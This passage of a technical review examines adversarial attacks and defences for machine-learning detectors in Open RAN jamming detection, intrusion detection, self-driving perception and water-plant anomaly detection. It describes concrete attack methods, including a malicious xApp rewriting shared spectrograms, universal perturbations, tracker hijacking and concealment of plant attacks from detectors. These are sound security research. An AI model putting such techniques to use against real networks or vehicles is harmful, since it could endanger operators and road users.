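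The ranges can differ between features, which suits traffic. A flag's range can cover both 0 and 1, and a packet count's range can allow increases but not decreases. But in a deep network, the ranges widen at each layer because the method partly loses track of how the values depend on one another. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that such methods need special training, work with fewer kinds of network and use a lot of memory on large models. They add that another family of methods, which limits how fast a network's output can change, can be ten times faster than smoothing but often certifies smaller regions.

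*BARS* compares smoothing with two deterministic methods, CROWN-IBP and the slower, more exact β-CROWN. Smoothing is faster in the published times, but the deterministic times include runs at 100 perturbation sizes to find the largest safe one. A defender who has already chosen a perturbation budget needs only one run. The table divides the published batch times by the number of inputs, and divides the deterministic times by a further 100 to give the time for a single budget.

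| Method | Kitsune, finding the radius | Kitsune, checking one budget | CADE, finding the radius | CADE, checking one budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 194 ms | 1.9 ms | 5.9 ms | 0.06 ms |
| β-CROWN | 10,055 ms | 101 ms | 148 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Plain smoothing | 13 ms | 13 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms |
| *BARS*, one noise distribution | 20 ms | 20 ms | 1.1 ms | 1.1 ms |

For a fixed budget, CROWN-IBP is about seven to nine times faster than plain smoothing, but it couldn't certify ACID because it has no suitable bounds for the sine functions that model uses.

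These are average times for large batches on a graphics card, so a single input would probably take longer. Smoothing a small flow detector still seems fast enough for a company network. If time falls in proportion to the number of copies, *BARS* with 200 copies could certify over 40,000 CADE records a second, enough for a link that produces 10,000 a second. A control unit in a car has no such card and can't wait for a batch to fill, so a deterministic check looks more promising for the small fixed networks used there than a vote over 200 copies.

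### Whether certification means security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certification does not yet make a model secure and may amount to "security theater". Their main point is that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of class whether or not the current class is correct, so an adversarial example can also have a certificate.

In one experiment, Li took the LLaMA3 model trained on HIKARI-2021 and tested it on three classes of CIC-IDS-2018 traffic, which has different features. The model never abstained and was right a third of the time, no better than chance. Two-thirds of the records therefore had certificates for the wrong class.

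Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers may not limit their changes according to the norm the certificate uses. An ℓ2 radius of 0.46 guarantees only 0.12 per feature if all 14 features change together. An attacker who can read the certificates also learns where adversarial examples can't be, which narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

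An operator might still treat a small radius as a warning sign, since altered records often end up near the decision boundary. *BARS* did this for disguised botnet traffic in ACID and caught every altered record, and about 5% of its alarms were false. But Cullen and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't guarantee that altered records will be near the boundary. *Certified but Fooled Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates* studies alterations designed to be imperceptible and to produce a wrong class with a large radius. The botnet test didn't include such an attack.

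In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues also consider the opposing view that a partial guarantee is better than none and that researchers write for technical users who understand its limits. They reply that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. That is a fair concern about how companies describe certificates, but it doesn't make the guarantee worthless.

The guarantee is useful for intrusion detection when the defender knows that the attacker can make only small changes to the features it covers. Suppose a detector labels a record benign with a radius of 0.4. Apart from a small chance of error, it would also label every record within 0.4 of that one benign. So if an attacker made this record by altering one that the detector would have caught, the change must have been larger than 0.4.

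## A jamming detector in a mobile network, attacked and defended

Of the three systems, the Open RAN controller is the most promising for defences developed for image models, because its input resembles a picture. In three studies, overlapping teams of researchers attacked xApps that recognise radio interference. Two of the studies also tested defences, and their results differ on which works better.

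### The detector and its two versions

A base station can pack data into a radio signal densely or sparsely. Dense signals carry more bits per second, but interference damages more of their data blocks. Engineers call each combination of density and error protection a modulation and coding scheme.

In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a small working network with a base station, one user device, a jammer and a controller. Their xApp detects whether the signal from the device to the base station is being jammed. If it finds no jammer, the controller sets the base station to the fastest scheme. Otherwise, the base station switches to an adaptive mode that slows down in poor conditions. Missing a jammer is the more harmful mistake, because the network then keeps sending easily corrupted signals through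 heavy interference. A false alarm probably does little harm, since the adaptive mode can still choose a fast scheme when interference is low.

One version of the xApp uses a convolutional network with 163,922 parameters to classify pictures of the signal. The base station sends the controller its last 10 milliseconds of raw signal, which is 76,800 samples. Another program turns these samples into a spectrogram, a 128-by-128-pixel greyscale picture that plots frequency against time, and saves it in a database that the xApps share.

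The other version uses four performance metrics: signal quality, data rate, the share of damaged blocks, and the scheme in use. Its network has only 6,546 parameters and takes the last 15 readings of each metric, 60 numbers in total. Readings arrive every half-second to a second, so each set of 15 spans roughly 7 to 14 seconds.

Without an attack, the two versions are 98% and 97.9% accurate. The task is fairly easy because it has only two classes and the jammer was strong.

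### An attack through the shared database

Sapavath, Kim and colleagues had already demonstrated the basic attack in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023). A malicious xApp on the same controller takes a picture from the database, alters it with FGSM or PGD, and puts it back for the detector to read. On synthetic 5G signals, PGD with a budget of 0.04 cut accuracy from 99.9% to zero. But they simulated the mobile network and tested no defence.

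Chiejina and colleagues repeated the attack on real radio signals. Their malicious xApp had a complete copy of the detector's model, an assumption they call "highly practical" because Open RAN is open. That seems generous to the attacker, since permission to use a shared database doesn't include access to another company's model. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% on spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% on metrics.

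The attack as described makes jammed signals look clean, which does not by itself explain an accuracy of 0%. On a test set with equal numbers of jammed and clean signals, the clean ones would still be classified correctly, and accuracy would be about 50%. The researchers must therefore have either counted only jammed signals or also made clean ones look jammed.

They then measured the attack's effect on the network. The device sent data for 90 seconds without jamming and 90 seconds with it, while the malicious xApp ran a five-step PGD attack or the one-step FGSM. Throughput fell and the share of damaged blocks rose, though the paper shows these results only as plots. FGSM did slightly more harm than PGD, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to PGD taking longer to alter the newest record, so the detector may read it first.

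This xApp can set individual pixels, which an attacker with only a radio transmitter cannot do. A person could easily see the changes at a budget of 0.03, but nobody looks at these pictures.

### Defensive distillation and its history

Chiejina and colleagues compared adversarial training with defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2016. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

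Pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, normally 1. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at T = 1, but 55% and 45% at T = 20.

In the original method, a "teacher" network trains at a high temperature T, and a "student" network of the same design then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities at the same T. Once deployed, the student runs at T = 1. To give a probability of 98% at T = 20, the student must produce scores that differ by about 80. At T = 1, that difference makes it almost perfectly certain, so a small change to the input has almost no effect on the error. The gradient is therefore close to zero and gives attacks such as FGSM and PGD no useful direction.

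However, the input may be as close to the decision boundary as before. Carlini and Wagner exploited this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017). Their attack works on the scores instead of the probabilities, and it fooled distilled image classifiers as reliably as ordinary ones. Chiejina and colleagues tried distillation on a mobile network seven years after it had failed on images, and they mention the Carlini-Wagner attack only as future work.

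Distillation looked excellent in the test. At the budget of 0.1, the distilled models were 96% accurate on spectrograms and 98.3% on metrics. Adversarial training helped somewhat with metrics but barely with spectrograms.

There are several reasons to doubt this result. The top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard loses about 20 points of accuracy at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. The distilled spectrogram model lost about two points at more than three times that budget, and the distilled metrics model did slightly better under attack than the original model did without an attack. An easy two-class task may explain part of the difference, but a hidden gradient would too. The paper also doesn't report whether the attacker recomputed the changes against the distilled model. It isn't clear how closely the defence followed the original recipe, because the paper gives the student's training temperature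 as 1 in one place and above 1 in another.

The comparison with adversarial training was also uneven, because the adversarially trained models were trained only on changes of 0.02, a fifth of the largest change tested. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) still cites the result as evidence that distillation works, although that paper is about tampering with training data.

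### One change prepared for every picture

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker has the model. Its malicious xApp can read the stored inputs and the detector's decisions, feedback that an attacker on a company network rarely gets. It collected 3,000 spectrograms with the detector's decisions and used them to train surrogate models. DenseNet121, a large image network, matched the detector's decisions on 99.6% of spectrograms, while MobileNetV2, which is smaller and faster, matched them on 82.8%.

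The attack was too slow to alter every spectrogram before the deadline. A single FGSM step took 1.4 seconds on the MobileNetV2 surrogate and 4 seconds on DenseNet121, so the attack missed 64.5% and 87.5% of spectrograms respectively. These rates are consistent with a new spectrogram arriving every half-second, since an attacker who needs 4 seconds per spectrogram can alter only one in eight. Iterative attacks such as PGD were even slower.

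Gajjar and colleagues therefore prepared a universal perturbation u in advance:

1. Start with u = 0 and a set of recorded pictures.
2. Add u to a picture. If the surrogate still gives its original answer, find the smallest extra change that flips the answer and add it to u.
3. If u now exceeds the budget, shrink it to fit.
4. Go through the pictures repeatedly until u fools the surrogate on a large enough share of them.

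During the attack, the xApp only has to add u to each new picture, which takes almost no time, but the same change can't work equally well on every picture. The table shows the detector's accuracy when the attacker has unlimited time.

| Budget ε | MobileNetV2, fresh change | MobileNetV2, universal change | DenseNet121, fresh change | DenseNet121, universal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 96.9% | 87.2% | 98.8% |
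| 0.3 | 48.9% | 84.7% | 39.8% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 38.2% | 59.8% | 22.1% | 37.3% |

With unlimited time, fresh changes lower accuracy more than the universal change in every row. With the deadline, the universal change lowers it more at the largest budget. DenseNet121 misses the deadline for 87.5% of pictures, so if the detector classifies nearly all unaltered pictures correctly, fresh changes leave overall accuracy at about 90%. The universal change leaves it at 37.3%. For MobileNetV2, the figures are about 78% with fresh changes and 59.8% with the universal change.

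However, the universal attack needs a very large budget. At 0.1, it barely affected the detector, whereas the 2024 attacker with a copy of the model reduced accuracy to 0% with the same budget. A budget of 0.5 lets each pixel change by up to half its range. Gajjar and colleagues point out that the average change was much smaller, about 0.16 per pixel, and that the universal attack did more damage than fresh attacks with a similar average change. A small average matters only if the operator checks the stored pictures for tampering.

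The attacker's computing times also look long. MobileNetV2 is designed to run on phones, and computing one gradient on a picture this small should take well under a second on a modern server. Better software might let an attacker compute fresh changes in time, so an operator shouldn't rely on this delay for protection.

In the working network, the universal change from the MobileNetV2 surrogate made the detector miss the jammer, so the base station stayed on its fast but fragile scheme. Throughput fell and more blocks arrived damaged. Freshly computed changes had an inconsistent effect because the detector often read the picture before it was altered.

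Gajjar and colleagues also attacked an application that saves power by switching cells off and works over minutes instead of milliseconds. Speed still mattered because the application covers many cells. Altering 500 inputs with PGD took almost 30 minutes, while a universal change could be applied immediately. In an emulated network, the attack made the application switch off two of six extra-capacity cells at a busy time, and throughput dropped sharply as their users crowded onto the remaining cell.

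### Why the ranking of the defences reversed

Gajjar and colleagues tested the same two defences, which they chose because neither adds any work when the model runs. Neither defence stopped the attack, but both increased the average change per pixel it needed to succeed. This time, adversarial training did better, raising the required change by 0.16, to about 0.35, while distillation raised it by 0.05.

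Two differences between the studies probably explain the reversal. The first is the attack. If distillation mainly hides the detector's gradient, it has little effect on an attacker who takes gradients from a surrogate. Gajjar and colleagues similarly argue that a sufficiently faithful copy cancels the benefit of distillation.

The other difference is in the training. The 2025 model trained on 10,500 altered pictures and 1,500 unaltered ones. The alterations came in seven sizes, from 0.02 to 0.5, so they were as large as those in the test. The training examples also came from the same DenseNet121 surrogate that the attacker used, which helped the model in a way a real operator couldn't count on, because a defender can't normally know which surrogate an attacker will choose.

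The newer study is more convincing, but it doesn't show that adversarial training makes the detector safe. An average change of 0.35 transforms the picture, so the defence made the attack much harder to hide. An attacker can still carry it out just as easily, because nothing in the database limits the size of a change.

The ranking was less clear for the power-saving application. Adversarial training was generally better at stopping the attacker from forcing a particular decision, but distillation was better against small changes.

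### How many passes fit in the control loop

Gajjar and colleagues ruled out randomized smoothing because it was too slow. Chiejina and colleagues' measurements let us check how much time the controller has.

| Step | Spectrograms | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Receive data from the base station | 272.0 ms | 52.39 ms |
| Forward data for processing | 132.68 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Process and store data | 97.02 ms | 1.07 ms |
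| Run the model once | 44.03 ms | 2.35 ms |
| Send the decision | 0.03 ms | 0.01 ms |
| Total | 545.7 ms | 55.84 ms |

If the total with one pass is t_total, the number of passes k that fit within a deadline D is at most

k = 1 + (D − t_total)/t_model,

rounded down. With the full second that the controller's slowest loop allows, the spectrogram version has 454.3 milliseconds left after its first pass, enough for ten more. It can therefore run the model 11 times in sequence. The metrics version can run it about 400 times in a second, or 19 times in 100 milliseconds. Neither version can meet a 10-millisecond deadline, even without a defence. These counts are optimistic, because they use typical times instead of worst-case ones and leave no time for anything else.

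Eleven passes are far too few for a useful certificate. With noise of σ = 0.25 and an error probability of 0.001, 11 unanimous votes certify a radius of about 0.02. If every pixel in the spectrogram changes by just 0.01, the total ℓ2 change is

0.01 × √16,384 = 1.28,

about 60 times that radius. Even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify only 0.95. More parallel hardware therefore wouldn't solve the problem at this noise level, although it would certainly allow more passes. A network this small should need much less than 44 milliseconds of actual computation, so processing the noisy copies as a batch would probably be far quicker than running them one by one.

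The metrics version has better prospects because it has only 60 inputs. About 400 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.53, which covers a change of up to 0.068 in every input at once. The 2024 attacks used changes of up to 0.1, so this covers a large part of their range. With 19 votes, the covered change per input drops to about 0.017. Nobody has tested whether this detector stays accurate with that much noise.

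The 100-millisecond deadline is also somewhat artificial for this version. New metrics arrive at most twice a second, so the detector has about half a second for each decision, enough for about 190 passes. A faster decision wouldn't help much because most of the 15 readings are several seconds old.

Metrics also seem the better choice because they are about as accurate as spectrograms and leave far more time for a defence. In *xAppGen* (2026), a language model wrote new versions of the detector from the same data, and the metrics version was 98.8% accurate, compared with 92.9% for the spectrogram version. *Disaggregated multi-domain interference classification for O-RAN* (Verbruggen, Sallouha and Pollin, 2026) instead divides an interference classifier among several parts of the network. This cut latency about ninefold and reduced classification performance by only 4%. Processing signals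 nearer the radio could also keep more of the raw data out of the shared database.

### Controlling access to the data

A robust model is an odd main defence against an attacker who can write to the database, because that attacker doesn't need an adversarial example. They could save a genuine spectrogram recorded when there was no jamming and copy it over every jammed one. The detector would correctly classify each copy as clean, so adversarial training and smoothing wouldn't help.

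The obvious remedy is to let each xApp change only its own data. According to Gajjar and colleagues, the Open RAN specifications already require operators to check an xApp's identity before it can use the shared database, and support role-based permissions. But an operator may grant an xApp write access when it only needs to read, and a properly signed xApp may contain malicious code that activates later. Practice may also lag behind the specifications. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) cites a study by the O-RAN Alliance's security group that found no robust authentication or authorisation for these databases.

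Another option is to check the xApps while they run. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues, 2026) has the controller request a hash, a short fingerprint of the program code, from each xApp and compare it with the hash of a trusted copy. A check takes less than 40 milliseconds and runs outside the control loop, so it doesn't delay decisions. It detected changes to the program but not changes elsewhere in memory. It would also miss an xApp that was malicious from the start, as in the studies above, because the trusted copy would contain the same malicious code.

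The controller can also look for suspicious data. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, trained a network to recognise false performance metrics from the previous ten records. It caught about 98% or more of the altered records and wrongly flagged about one genuine record in 10,000. With 500 users each sending one record a second, that is around 180 false alarms an hour. The check took about 7 milliseconds for 50 users and 74 milliseconds for 500, which fits in a one-second loop. However, the false values in the test were 20% to 50% too high, and the researchers didn't try values designed to fool the network. They also assumed the tampering happens before data reaches the controller, so a malicious xApp could still alter a record after the check.

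### What a signature can and can't prove

Digital signatures address this gap more directly. If the base station signs each set of metrics with a secret key, the detector can verify that no other xApp has changed them. Each record also needs a signed time or serial number, or an attacker could reuse an old record. For spectrograms, the program that creates them would also have to sign them, because the base station's signature covers only the raw samples.

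Encrypting the connection between the base station and the controller is not enough, because it doesn't protect records once they are in the database. Encryption also adds overhead, which *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) puts at 57 bytes per packet plus the time to encrypt for IPsec, a standard encryption protocol. The metric reports in Alimohammadi and Mayhoub's test network were about 100 to 200 bytes long, so IPsec would make them roughly 30% to 60% larger.

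Signatures prove who sent a measurement and that nobody changed it afterwards, but an attacker may still influence what the sender measures. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, gives the example of a device that deliberately creates a bad radio condition and reports it truthfully. Every signature is valid, but the controller acts on a condition the attacker created.

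Al-Eryani also studies attackers who falsify some measurements, and asks when a safety monitor can still tell whether to take over from a learned controller. Suppose a safe and a dangerous state of the network differ in only four measurements, and the attacker can falsify any two. In the safe state, the attacker gives the first two their dangerous values. In the dangerous state, the attacker gives the last two their safe values. The monitor then receives the same readings in both cases, so no monitor can distinguish the two states, however good its model is. To withstand q false measurements, a monitor must therefore be able to tell safe states from dangerous ones without any given 2q of its measurements.

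This condition is easier to meet if the attacker cannot alter some of the measurements. In Al-Eryani's example network, three trusted counters inside the base station raised the number of false measurements the monitor could tolerate from two to six. The exact result assumes noise-free measurements. An attacker who can push the network close to its safety limit can still force the monitor to take over.

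The base station's own count of damaged blocks is a natural trusted measurement for the jamming detector. The base station could return to the adaptive mode whenever that count stays high, regardless of the xApp's output. A malicious xApp could still fool the detector, but the network would stop using the fragile scheme once the damage was clear.

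## From a wrong prediction to physical harm

A detector that is right in 99% of 1,000 video frames makes ten mistakes. If the mistakes are scattered, a driving system that combines many frames may be able to ignore them. If they come one after another at 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 4.5 metres without detecting what is in front of it. Robust accuracy is the same in both cases, because it is an average over separate inputs. It also doesn't measure how close the obstacle is or whether a later part of the system corrects the mistake.

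### Around the control loop

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a stop sign:

1. A camera takes 20 pictures a second.
2. A trained model, the object detector, draws a box around the sign in each picture.
3. A tracker matches each box with earlier ones and estimates where the sign is.
4. A planner decides that the car must stop at the line.
5. A controller works out how hard to brake.
6. The car slows down, so the camera takes its next picture from a different place than it would have done otherwise.

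The last step closes the loop, because each output affects later inputs. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that each layer passes its output to the next with little human oversight, so an error in the detector can grow before it reaches the brakes.

It can also shrink. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be and then moves its estimate part of the way towards the detected position:

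new estimate = prediction + K × (detected position − prediction),

where K is between 0 and 1. With K = 0.2 and a stationary object, one detection that is 5 metres off shifts the estimate by 1 metre, and correct detections soon bring it back. If an attack shifts every detection by 5 metres, the error reaches about 4.5 metres after ten frames.

Industrial plants have similar loops, with pumps and valves in place of brakes, but the physical process is often slower. One false reading barely changes the level of a tank that takes an hour to fill, but an hour of false readings could make it overflow.

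### Several frames in a row

A typical tracker also adds an object after H consecutive detections and deletes it after R consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2023) reports that Baidu's driving software, Apollo, uses H = 4 and R = 6. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) cites a recommendation of H = 6 and R = 60 for a camera that records 30 frames a second.

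If an attack hides an object in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, it hides the object in R given consecutive frames with probability pᴿ. For p = 0.7, that is 12% for six frames and about one in two billion for 60. Even an attack that works in 98% of frames hides the object in all 60 only 30% of the time.

A sticker on a stop sign that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, because the sticker is still there and the light and viewing angle are almost the same. The table compares three attacks that each hide the sign in about 70% of frames on average. The middle column gives the chance that the detector misses the sign at least six frames in a row within 40 frames (two seconds at 20 frames a second).

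| How the misses occur | Six particular frames | Six in a row within 40 frames | Sixty particular frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 12% | 83% | 0.00000005% |
| In 98% of frames on 70% of approaches, and in 5% on the rest | 62% | 70% | 21% |
| In every frame on 70% of approaches, and in none on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Nearly all the apparent protection from the 60-frame rule comes from assuming that misses are independent. The six-frame rule gives little protection with or without that assumption if the attacker has two seconds. Correlation lowers the attacker's chance under the six-frame rule from 83% to 70%, because independent misses will usually occur six in a row at some point, while a sticker that doesn't suit the conditions fails throughout.

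Longer rules also make a tracker slower to react. At 30 frames a second, waiting for six detections takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 2.7 metres. A tracker that needs 60 misses to delete an object will keep a false one for two seconds.

### When fooling the detector wasn't enough

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from several distances, and measured how often four object detectors missed them. In a driving simulator, they then made the detector miss signs at the same rates and passed its output to a tracker, planner and controller. The best attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, but no attack caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour.

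The attacks mostly worked when the sign was far away. At 30 miles an hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres away, one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. At that rate, if misses were independent, the chance of six in a row would be less than one in a million.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where the car must decide to brake. Violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs. The average success rate per frame rose much less, from 41% to 62% for one detector, so a defender who looked only at that average would have badly underestimated the increase in violations.

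Their first result also depended on the braking rate and tracker settings. When the car braked more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. An older attack that hides pedestrians with a patterned T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of runs on average without being redesigned. The simulator also removed detections independently within each range of distances, so it did not model the streaks of consecutive misses that a real sticker would probably cause. The zero result therefore applies to a few stop-sign attacks under particular conditions, and gives no general reason to think that cars are safe from attacks on their detectors.

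Real driving software may make attacks harder in other ways. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that Apollo smooths the paths of other vehicles before predicting where they will go, and may make no prediction for a vehicle that is barely moving. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could therefore work on a simple research system but fail on Apollo.

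### Using the tracker to make the error last

Jia and colleagues' attack exploits the tracker's rules by removing the real box around a car and creating another slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box with the car and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack ends, the real car is too far from the predicted position to match. The tracker keeps following a car that isn't there until it has counted R misses, and does not track the real one until it has counted H detections. The attack needed two or three frames on average. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the car.

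*ControlLoc* (2024) carried out this attack physically, using a 29-inch printed patch on the back of a car. It reports that the patch fooled Apollo's detector and tracker in 77.5% of test videos. In a simulator, the false tracks caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of runs. The simulation seems to have started from attacks that had already fooled the tracker, so the combined rate would be nearer 63%.

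An attack can also use the self-driving car's movement. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed pattern for the side of another vehicle. As the self-driving car approaches, its view of the pattern changes, and the detected position of the patterned vehicle shifts a little further in each frame. That vehicle then appears to be cutting in, so the self-driving car brakes. The errors are correlated, as in the lower rows of the table, and together they look like ordinary driving.

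The attack caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases. But Ju and colleagues chose scenes in which the vehicle was already close to the car's path and the viewing angle changed enough, so the figure applies to situations that favour the attack. They also added the pattern to recorded video by computer, so braking couldn't change what the camera saw next, as it would on a real road.

### Measuring harm in the loop

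A useful test for these systems measures the effect on the car, the tank or, as in the jamming experiments, the network's throughput. An intermediate option is to count errors after tracking, as *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) recommends, because attacks can split one object's track or create tracks for objects that don't exist.

Driving simulators often use a driving score. *AD²* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each type of offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one vehicle scores 48, the same as a car that freezes after 48% of its route without hitting anything. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by separately reporting how often the car is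 blocked, leaves the road or collides.

Collisions are rare, so researchers also measure time to collision, which is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) applies this measure to cars that share sensor data. In a simulator where the attacked car could react, a false report made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the attacked car's lane. The attacked car braked late in four of ten runs, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5. In the worst run it was 0.1 seconds, with the car still moving at 22 kilometres an hour.

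*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,870 vehicles, a fifth of which sent false radio messages about their movements or about hazards. Another 150 vehicles used fixed rules to adjust their speed according to the messages they received. The attack therefore wasn't on a trained model, but the results show how a false input can spread through traffic.

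| Type of false message | Collisions | Encounters under 1.5 seconds from collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 794 |
| Speed | 105 | not stated |
| Vehicle dimensions | 66 | 861 |
| All nine types combined | 66 | 859 |

Every other type gave between 60 and 76 collisions. If collisions vary like random counts, differences of ten either way could easily be due to chance, so only the result for false speeds is clear. But only 17 of the 105 collisions in the false-speed runs involved a vehicle that was acting on a false message at the time. In one of these runs, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of over 46 metres per second, and the vehicle behind sped up and hit it two seconds later.

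The harm also spread through vehicles that sent accurate messages. One vehicle started moving because of a false message and correctly reported its new speed, which caused a second vehicle to start moving. A check on the first vehicle's report would have found nothing wrong. Gaber and colleagues switched off message security, and they switched off the simulator's check for a safe following speed while vehicles followed the messages. They also ran a single traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so the counts don't predict how often real cars would crash.

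### Live data, but no control of the car

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, tested three models that predict the path a human driver would take. They trained the models on recorded driving at German intersections, then ran them on live data in an Audi Q8 test car. The test was open-loop, meaning the models' predictions did not affect the steering or brakes.

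Each model receives 97 numbers: four about the car's own movement, three about the lane, eight about each of the ten nearest road users, and ten flags that show which of those road users exist. It returns a path of 20 steps. Without an attack, the paths ended within about 0.1 metres of the correct point. One-step FGSM raised this error to between 1.9 and 3.0 metres, and ten-step PGD to between 5.3 and 8.0 metres.

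This shows that models with almost the same ordinary accuracy can all be very sensitive to altered inputs, even with real sensor noise, but not that a car would end up 8 metres off course. A car that replans ten times a second follows only the beginning of each path before replacing it. An open-loop test also starts each prediction from the car's true position. If the model were controlling the car, each prediction would start from wherever the last error had taken it, and later predictions might correct that error or add to it.

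The attack is also hard to interpret because it changed all 97 numbers by up to 0.05 in their original units. If these are metres and radians, the limit is 5 centimetres for a position and about 3 degrees for a heading, which seem modest, but a change of 0.05 in curvature turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The attack could also change a flag from 0 to 0.05, which is meaningless because a flag can only be 0 or 1. Mohan and colleagues assume that the attacker has bypassed or compromised the perception system and can set these values directly.

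### Hiding damage at a water plant

At an industrial plant, an attacker who is already causing physical damage may use adversarial examples to prevent an alarm. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies detectors that learn how a water network's readings normally vary together. If a pump starts, for example, the flow and pressure should change too. Each detector is an autoencoder that raises an alarm if its reconstruction error stays high.

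The data came from a simulated water network with 43 sensors and from WADI, a physical test plant in Singapore with 82. The simplest way to hide an attack was to replay sensor readings from a normal day. On the simulated network, this reduced the share of attack periods detected from 60% to zero when the attacker controlled every sensor. When the attacker controlled fewer than about 95% of the sensors, replaying old readings made detection more likely, because they no longer matched the genuine readings from the other sensors.

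More careful attackers did much better. On WADI, an attacker who knew the detector cut detection from 68% to 12% by changing the readings of only four sensors. Finding the values with the smallest reconstruction error took an average of 0.6 seconds per set of readings. WADI records one set a second, so the attack was usually just fast enough. An attacker who didn't know the detector trained an autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. With access to one of the plant's controllers, this attacker cut detection to 36%, and the attack took about 5 milliseconds.

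Erba and colleagues also attacked the detector live at the plant. They disturbed the process in five ways, and the detector caught four. When they disguised the disturbances with either method, it caught none. This shows that the attack can keep up with a running plant, which most studies don't show. But the researchers simulated the changes to the readings and let the attacker change every sensor, so the result doesn't show that an attacker who controls only four sensors could do the same. They also didn't measure how much more damage an undetected attack would cause. The plant's controllers could still receive the true readings, so the attack mainly deprived the operators of a warning.

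In a larger system, an attacker may have to fool several models in turn. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a way to plan such an attack. Their paper is a work in progress without measured results. Their example is a car with six states, including lane keeping, decelerating, parking and stopped, and an attacker who wants it to stop. If an attack works with probability α, and the car would have moved to the desired state anyway with probability q, the chance of reaching it in the next step is

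α + (1 − α)q.

Suppose an attack on a decelerating car works half the time, and the car would otherwise stop one time in ten. The total chance is 55%. If an attack on a parking car works only 20% of the time, but the car would otherwise stop half the time, the total is 60%. The attacker should therefore push the car towards parking, even though the models it uses there are harder to fool. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

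If a defender strengthens only the weakest model, the attacker might just take another route. However, Choi and colleagues give each state a fixed probability of success, as if every attempt were independent. Attempts are not independent when a sticker works either continuously or never.

### Safeguards outside the model

A plausibility check rejects values that break physical rules, such as a car's position jumping sideways or a tank's level rising faster than its pipes allow. It needs little computation and doesn't depend on the model's gradients, but it can't detect false values that obey the rules. The false cut-in in Ju's experiment looked like a normal manoeuvre, and many of the wrong paths in Mohan's test were smooth enough for a car to follow. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) considers covert attackers, who alter the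 commands sent to a plant and disguise the effect in its readings.

A check that finds a false value may not be able to recover the true one. If a rule requires pressure to stay above 2 bar and the reading is 1, the nearest permitted value is 2, but the true pressure might be 5. *Logic-Diff* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026) therefore uses such rules to guide a diffusion model that repairs the readings before a forecast and adjusts the forecast afterwards. The rules can also cover timing, for example that a rise at one sensor must follow a rise at another within a set period. The paper reports smaller errors on city and drone data than with adversarial training, purification or smoothing. But the diffusion model is another trained model in the loop, with its own running time and possible errors.

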